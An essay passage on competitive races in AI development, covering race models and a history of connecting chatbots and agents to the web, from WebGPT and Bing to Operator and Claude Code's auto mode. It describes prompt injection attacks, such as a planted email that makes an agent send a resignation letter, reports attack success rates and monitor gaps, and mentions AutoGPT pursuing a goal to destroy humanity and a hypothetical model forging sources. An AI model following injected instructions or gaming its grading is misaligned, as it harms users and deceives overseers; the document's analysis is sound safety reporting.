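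The two teams have made themselves worse off, since each now expects a payoff of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would expect if both had kept complete safety. But neither gains by returning to complete safety alone, because it would then win only one race in eight against a rival whose safety level is 0.5.

Halving enmity to 0.5 brings the two teams back to complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They think people have less influence over μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little.

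### Why information raises the risk

The result that surprised them is that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When everyone knows everything, the stronger team always wins, but it has to discourage the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, so the leader lowers its own safety until overtaking isn't worth the danger, at *s* = Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, which carries a 70% chance of disaster. The runner-up would then need to abandon every precaution just to draw level, and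 a certain disaster is no better for it than losing. With μ = 2 and at the same enmity, the two teams are close enough for the leader to cut some safety three quarters of the time.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A weak team can win only by reducing safety, and it gives up little by doing so because it will probably lose anyway. With two teams and enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a stronger team is more careful.

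A team with no information can't tell whether it is weak or in a close race, so it has to choose one level of safety for every case. With μ = 2, cutting safety gains it too little on average to be worthwhile. A team with information can cut safety in just the cases where it gains enough from doing so.

In the table, halving enmity removes the danger only if nobody knows any team's capability. AI companies now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores, so the other two columns describe them better. In the second row, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, so the model doesn't support a general rule in favour of secrecy.

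Adding competitors does not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, a dangerous team can win only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams. At enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. At μ = 1, five teams are riskier than two, with a 72% chance of disaster compared with 56%.

### From less safety to more access

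Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss internet access, but one can apply their model by treating a lower *s* as wider access or fewer human checks. It fits a company that could release a browsing agent this month or spend three more months testing how the agent handles malicious web pages. If a competitor is close, the company may lose the market by waiting.

The model fits AI companies poorly in other ways. Its race has one winner and one chance of disaster, whereas companies release one product after another and can learn from small failures. They can also grant partial access, such as a browser without a payment card. The model has no customers who leave after an accident, as airlines did after the 737 MAX crashes, and no regulator that could set a minimum safety level *s* for every team.

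The model's most important omission may be that safety work can improve a product. In the model, each increase in safety reduces a team's lead. But a business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files, so a developer selling to that business has less to gain from skipping safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for optimism depends largely on such purchases. The model applies better to precautions that customers can't see or don't value, such as those that protect people who are neither buyer nor seller. Even there, its percentages are calculated from assumed numbers and aren't estimates of any real risk.

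### Later models of speed and safety

In the 2013 model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, which gives a team in a close race a strong reason to cut safety precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck, so a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise openness often helps, because many teams learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. The paper also allows the losers' systems to do harm, which usually raises the risk because each team can then rely on the others to be careful.

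*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries with a formula that shows how much luck matters. Suppose two rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, and one gives up 15% of its safety while the other pauses. The first rival's chance rises to only about 54% if the formula's measure of uncertainty is 1, but to 82% if it is 0.1. The temptation to cut safety therefore depends partly on whether companies think a lead of a few months will decide who wins.

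People may also take more risks when a technology becomes safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which players may wait until they understand a technology better. If the technology becomes safer, a player may deploy something it would have held back, which can raise total risk, although beyond a certain point further improvements reduce it. Similarly, a company that gets a better filter for malicious web pages might give its AI agent a payment card it had previously withheld.

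Economists have also modelled how the number of competitors affects safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) When there are more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

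A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Success earns the winner 10, a disaster costs every firm 20, and there is a 40% chance of disaster whoever wins. Winning is worth −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build the system. A firm that stands aside while a rival builds it expects −8, because it would share in any disaster but has no chance of earning the 10. If it joins the race and wins half the time, it expects −5. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

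Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few developers.

Models of such races differ on whether more competitors make them more dangerous. Polborn (2025), who co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, had earlier analysed a contest in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. All the players in that contest end up equally active even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. The number of AI companies therefore doesn't show how dangerous a race is unless we know which of these contests it resembles.

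Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that firms choose only once. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace of its own. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. In a simple version with a constant risk, the two firms together do better by keeping pace if the chance of disaster exceeds about 5% a year.

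Each firm also wants to get ahead of the other, so they may not do what is best for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At risks in between, either racing or holding back can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the risk. A firm that underestimates it, like the board in Carlsmith's argument, could race when the true risk is high enough that it should hold back.

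Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a large lead before the other firm responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. In the 2013 model, teams had no chance to respond to each other, so openness could only help a team decide how much safety to give up.

### People playing the race

These models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race online for small sums of money. They recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338. Each player represented a company and faced one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and always paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each later round had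 a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The planned comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed no difference, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The prize structure may explain some of this. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, a player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, with a setback risk of less than 7%.

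Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that players imitated their competitors: a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in their title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and that result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis.

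The experiment shows people accepting a risk to themselves to win a race for a prize of £2. It can't show how they would have behaved without a competitor, because every player had one, or how they would treat a danger to outsiders, because players risked only their own winnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models on the same game, extends it to more than two companies, and reports that the models play more extreme strategies than people do.

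### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. In late 2025 they ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

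The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by late 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With practical, affordable precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell only to 12%. But when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

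These figures are opinions, probably from people more worried than most. The experts volunteered, rated only risks they said they knew about, and had no track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 24 risks also overlap. A race causes harm indirectly, for example through a cyberattack by a system released too early, so some experts may have counted the same disaster under two risks.

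## Putting chatbots on the web, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI connected a language model to the live web about a year before it released ChatGPT. By spring 2023, Microsoft had put a newer OpenAI model into its search engine, OpenAI was linking ChatGPT to travel sites and shops, and hobbyists were running GPT-4 in loops that could continue without anyone's approval. The companies explained many of these decisions in their documents, so their stated motives can often be separated from those other people attributed to them.

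### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes training versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of a web page and its past actions. It then issued one of ten commands, such as searching Microsoft's Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands it stopped browsing and wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

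The model learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model learned from most of these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

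Browsing gave users sources they could check and more recent information than GPT-3's training data contained. It also made the answers easier to grade, because judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. But Nakano and colleagues warned that training on these grades rewards a model for picking sources that look convincing, and that citations make wrong answers seem more authoritative. On a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, which was better than GPT-3 alone but worse than people. One false answer, taken from an unreliable website, was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

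The WebGPT paper has a short section on the risks of live access. It says that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. If the model ever stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning (training that rewards whatever earns a good score) would probably strengthen the habit. The paper rates the risk as very low for WebGPT because the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and was far too weak to find a way around those limits. It adds that the burden of proving such access safe should grow as models become more capable, even during training.

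Critics who had expected developers to isolate AI mostly accepted that GPT-3 could do little damage with a browser, but they objected to the direction of the research. They thought that rewarding a model for what it does on the open internet favours systems that plan and act where many actions can't be undone, and that publication would encourage others to try it. The best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning, though the team trained other versions that did. One critic noted that on a badly built website, just following a link can log a user out or delete a file.

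Jacob Hilton, who co-led the project, discussed this worry in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* and found the case for it weak. He argued that more capable AIs need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would add much safety, and those would greatly hinder research. He preferred to discover bad behaviour while the stakes were low, but suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real side effects. The critics thought his premise was a reason to restrict access more, since a capable model could do great harm with only a little. They also thought mild limits were worth having, for instance because they make it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people.

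A defender of the project replied that a model without internet access has to be more capable to do the same work, and that capability is the main source of danger. On this view, a weaker model with a browser is safer than a stronger model without one. The argument is good if developers give models internet access instead of making them more capable, but OpenAI went on to do both.

Nothing in the WebGPT paper points to a commercial motive. Hilton described WebGPT as an early attempt at models that rarely state falsehoods, and as practice for aligning far more powerful systems. It still contributed to OpenAI's products. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a version that people could chat with, and OpenAI later named WebGPT among the forerunners of ChatGPT's browser. Facebook's researchers had connected a chatbot to a search engine about six months before WebGPT, but theirs received search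 results and couldn't click through pages.

### Bing and the search market

Microsoft launched its new Bing on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The chatbot combined a newer OpenAI model with current web information from Bing. It could recommend a hotel in Paris but couldn't book one.

In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors on launch day, Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for its search business, said that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's whole advertising business had brought in nearly $18 billion over the previous year. Bing had just over 3% of the search market and Google almost 93%, according to figures quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*. Chat answers cost more to produce than a page of links, but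 Ockenden expected extra users and better-targeted advertisements to bring in more than the added cost.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the same call that its small share let the company experiment and release features very quickly. Her remark resembles the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that knows it is weak gives up little by taking risks. Microsoft had little to lose in search if a chatbot embarrassed it, while Google had most of the market to lose. Microsoft did, however, have a reputation to protect in its much larger software business.

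Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", Fortune (2023) reported. He spoke of "the first day of a new race" in an interview published by TechCentral. The day before Microsoft's launch, Google had announced that it was opening its own chatbot, Bard, to testers and would release it to the public within weeks. Microsoft's wish to speed up its rival is well documented, but the evidence on whether it cut any safety work to do so is weaker.

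### Warnings before the launch

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sidney. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* covered the post after it resurfaced in February 2023. Programmer Simon Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* quoted replies in which the chatbot declared itself "perfect and superior" and refused all feedback. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that those tests had informed the new Bing. Fortune could not confirm that the replies in the complaint were genuine.

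The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Fortune, drew a harsher conclusion, though he phrased it as something too crazy to be true. He suggested that Microsoft knew how badly the chatbot could behave and "powered through", forcing Google to abandon its own caution. The forum post doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a warning reached one of Microsoft's websites, not that anyone involved in the launch read it. The Indian tests had also used earlier models. Still, Microsoft had been testing chat features for more than two years, and the complaint described much the same behaviour people reported in February.

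Within days of the launch, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the exchange unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep. *Bing Unbound* quotes another conversation, in which the chatbot claimed it could bypass people's security and privacy without their noticing. But it had no email account or payment card to act on what it wrote, so the damage was limited to upset users and an embarrassed company.

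Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that users in the trial had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up and liked the citations, which made facts easier to check. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering or pick up the user's tone. Microsoft argued that it could not improve such a product "solely in the lab", and later said that conversations this long would not typically come up in its internal testing. Some users had already asked Microsoft to let Bing book flights and send email for them.

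Microsoft then capped the length of conversations, a change it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It lost little by doing so, since most users found their answer within five turns (a turn being one question and one reply) and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later it began to loosen the cap, as My TechDecisions reported. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, Digital Trends and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported the later increases.

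| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Both limits had quadrupled in six weeks. Microsoft said users wanted longer chats back, and one of its executives cited steady progress on quality. Those reasons may well be true, but outsiders had no evidence of the progress beyond Microsoft's statements. In May, Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened the chatbot to everyone.

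Companies take risks for the revenue they expect, and Microsoft expected far more from Bing chat than it got. Fortune noted that Bing was still a minor player in search when Nadella testified in the antitrust case against Google in October 2023. He later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

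### What OpenAI said about racing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how it was tested. In the card, OpenAI said it was particularly concerned that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

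OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the timing and manner of the release would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI didn't wait, but the card doesn't cite fear of losing customers or its lead as a reason.

The eight-month delay was also shorter in practice. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it, so members of the public had been talking to a version of the model for five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the risks.

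### ChatGPT plugins

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that ChatGPT could browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. It released these tools in stages, starting with a small group from a waiting list that gave priority to developers and paying subscribers. In May, OpenAI opened browsing and outside companies' plugins to all its subscribers. In July, it did the same for the code tool, which had the tightest sandbox of the three.

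The browser could only send GET requests, which let it read websites but not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. It ran the browser separately from its other systems, limited how fast it made requests, and had it obey websites' instructions not to visit them. The code tool ran Python in a sandbox with no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

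ChatGPT couldn't fill in forms through OpenAI's own browser, but it could change users' records through some third-party plugins. Companies including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier described their services in a form the model could read. Users chose which plugins to switch on, and the model called them when a request seemed to need them. Zapier alone offered more than 50,000 actions in over 5,000 apps, including some that changed stored data, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023).

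OpenAI knew this was riskier. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. They could also carry out *prompt injection*, in which text the model reads, such as a web page, works as an instruction. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users when a plugin was working, but it gave far less detail about these measures than about the browser. By June, outside researchers were examining the plugins in OpenAI's store. Iqbal and colleagues read the plugins' code and tried them out to see which kinds of attack they made possible.

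OpenAI gave user demand as its reason for introducing plugins, writing that users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch. It also cited its own working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than those without. The announcement doesn't mention competitors, so any claim that OpenAI was responding to Google or Microsoft is an inference.

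Users got recent news, links to sources, and help with mathematics, data and file conversion, but they had to check the results. When Roose tried a chatbot on his inbox, it misread some information and made some up. Fortune, commenting on his test, concluded that people would still need to verify every piece of outside information and its source.

The riskiest kind of access was not the most popular. Willison (2023) noted in June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said plugins had not yet found a real market. Willison used the browser and the code tool daily but no outside company's plugin regularly. If this one user's experience was typical, customers in 2023 wanted a chatbot to look things up and do calculations much more than to act for them.

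Browsing caused trouble for publishers, who had no part in the deal between OpenAI and its users. Users found that they could give ChatGPT the address of a paywalled article and get the text for free. OpenAI withdrew the feature in the summer of 2023, as The Verge recounted, and restored it in September. In this case a developer reduced access to protect outsiders, but those outsiders could see what they were losing and had the means to take legal action.

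### AutoGPT

A week after the plugins announcement, the video-game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The user typed in a role and a few goals. AutoGPT sent these to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API (the interface through which programmers pay to use its models), along with a list of commands for tasks such as searching the web, writing files and running code. GPT-4 returned a plan and a command, AutoGPT carried out the command and sent back the result, and the cycle repeated. WebGPT had worked in much the same way, but OpenAI had written its commands, while AutoGPT's were written by Richards and could be added to by anyone who downloaded the program.

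OpenAI had considered the possibility of such loops. According to the GPT-4 system card, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had connected early versions of the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The group found the model ineffective at spreading and gathering resources on its own. AutoGPT attracted a huge following within weeks, but even on simpler tasks it often repeated itself or lost track of its goal.

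Richards gave the program away, but OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the amount of text it processed, so it earned money each time the program's loop ran. A developer can therefore profit from autonomy it never designed or tested, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted people to build autonomous agents. OpenAI could cut off customers who broke its rules, but its read-only browser and sandbox protected only people using ChatGPT.

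AutoGPT needed the user's approval for every command unless "continuous mode" was on, a setting its documentation described as potentially dangerous and did not recommend. In April 2023, someone turned on continuous mode and told AutoGPT to destroy humanity, and the program looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

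## Selling agents that act for their users, 2024 to 2026

AutoGPT often got stuck, but about eighteen months later large developers began selling agents with the same basic design. The model chooses each action, and a program carries it out and sends back the result. Before acting, the program checks what the user has permitted and may ask for approval.

A developer can make the program stop for the user's approval before every action of a given kind, or train the model to request approval before important actions. The second method interrupts the user less often, but it fails whenever the model misclassifies an important action as unimportant.

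### What an approval step costs

In an invented example, a small firm asks an agent to copy its records into new accounting software, and the job takes 100 actions. The agent needs five seconds for each action, and the user needs 20 seconds to read and approve each one.

| Actions the user approves | User's time | Total time | Jobs one user could approve in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 33 min 20 s | 41 min 40 s | 14 |
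| The 5 riskiest | 1 min 40 s | 10 min | 288 |
| None | None | 8 min 20 s | No limit |

If the user has to approve every step, they spend more than half an hour on the job and might do it almost as quickly by hand. A model that worked twice as fast would shorten the job by only 10%, because the user's part takes four fifths of the time. This applies Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law to office work.

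The seller also loses revenue, because a company that charges for the text its model processes earns nothing while the agent waits for an answer. A customer running dozens of agents at once could still approve only 14 of these jobs a day. If the agents asked about only the five riskiest actions, the same customer could buy twenty times as much work.

Approvals can still be worth the user's time. At £30 an hour, a 20-second approval costs the user about 17p. If one action in 1,000 would do £1,000 of damage and the user always caught it, each approval would prevent £1 of expected loss. But the user has a financial reason to count only the firm's own losses. If the mistake would instead send a stranger's bank details to the wrong address, the firm may lose little, and the approval can seem not worth 17p.

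### What developers said at launch

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer. The model processed screenshots, calculated how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicked and typed. Computer use could in principle operate any program made for people, whereas ChatGPT's plugins worked only with services set up for them.

Claude wasn't very good at using a computer when Anthropic introduced the feature in 2024. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 70% to 75% for people. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage, and in another it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental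 and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. It also reported that firms including Canva and DoorDash were already trying the feature on tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps.

In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic defended the early release. It said its models didn't yet need the stricter safeguards it planned for systems with catastrophic risks, so it thought it better to find the problems now than to introduce computer use in a much more dangerous model. Hilton had defended WebGPT in a similar way. This argument depends on developers holding back later models if the problems remain. Anthropic had already named one of these problems, prompt injection, and no developer has since eliminated it.

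This launch is weak evidence against the normal-technology view under the test proposed earlier. Anthropic provided the access while it was still warning about known faults, but the first users were software developers who had to set the feature up themselves, and Anthropic hadn't let the model use the internet during this training.

OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser that could order groceries or book a table. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the model attempted 100 typical tasks without any safeguards and made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

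OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm important actions reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It had trained the model to ask, and in a test of 607 tasks the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Operator also refused banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user looked at another page or stopped responding. OpenAI first released Operator to a limited group to monitor how people used it.

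In May, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and kept the same layers of safeguards. Two months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

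The new agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, but worse at protecting private data. It resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and send out sensitive information, compared with 75% for Operator running on o3. It refused risky financial tasks such as account transfers 89% of the time, down from 98%. The tests left out the filters and monitors OpenAI had built around the model, so they don't show how often attacks on the finished product would have worked. OpenAI widened access even though the model had not improved in every way that mattered for that access.

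For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept watch mode, restricted the terminal's network connection and turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract it. It said it might revisit each measure. Its chief executive also publicly warned about the new agent. The OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) classed the warning as a hazard, meaning a credible risk, because nobody had yet reported any harm.

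Buyers can learn a lot about an agent from documents that its seller writes. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted at MIT, records what developers disclose about their agents. Its entry *ChatGPT Agent* cites OpenAI's own system card as evidence of the product's safety training. The entry identifies no policy written specifically for this agent on how it should behave on other people's websites. Agents' behavior on those sites has since led to disputes with the owners. Buyers can read the system card before giving the agent a password, but website owners can't choose who sends an agent to their site.

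### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers can train it to treat the page only as information, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will. An attacker can therefore put instructions on a page or in an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them.

The risk grew when developers put agents inside people's ordinary browsers, where the user is already logged in to email, work and shopping accounts. OpenAI did this with its ChatGPT Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker found. The attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive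 a resignation letter.

OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and sent the improved version to all Atlas users, but wrote that prompt injection, like online fraud, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to review their emails and take whatever action was needed.

That advice is sound, but following it means giving up much of what people bought the agent for. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, presents it as an important model for managing agents. An assistant that handles someone's email necessarily has all three. Removing any one would make data theft much harder, but then the assistant either couldn't read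 the inbox or couldn't reply.

Developers have published many measurements of how often attacks succeed. In the table below, the February 2026 figures come from Anthropic's documentation, as reported by VentureBeat. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for its successor, OpenAI's current flagship, come from the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

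| Published | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 23% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 33% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's latest model | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| February 2026 | The same | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content | 3.77% |
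| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content | 0.21% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The tests differ too much for the column to show a trend. The comparisons between Sol and Astra are fairer because OpenAI ran both models through the same tests. Astra did far better on the automated attacks, and on Gray Swan's collection, where Sol had failed 27% of the time. The table also shows how much persistence helps an attacker. A failure rate of 0.21% is low for one user reading one malicious email, but if a criminal sent equally good attacks to 100,000 agents, about 210 would work.

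In July 2026, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare its agents with OpenAI's. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent, when a second automated check reviewed the models' actions. In Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, attacks on Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with automated review and 19.03% without it. The 720 attacks covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The test also predates Astra and left out safeguards built into each company's own browser tools.

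### How approval became optional

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but many stopped wanting to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn being one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggested that existing models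 could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

The same research covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% of these actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers had built.

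By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a separate AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

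Anthropic compared auto mode with its older system, which asked users to approve commands, in a study of 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

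In the accounting example, an approval cost 17p and saved an expected £1 if the user always caught the dangerous action. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it saves less than 14p, which is less than it costs. However, the testers worked in a made-up environment, and people guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

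Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about agents that delete the wrong file by accident.

The findings support the prediction, made by Gwern and by Narayanan and Kapoor, that people who must approve everything will stop checking. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies will find other controls. But people evidently read some requests, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks. A developer could therefore ask users to make a few important decisions and leave the rest to automated review.

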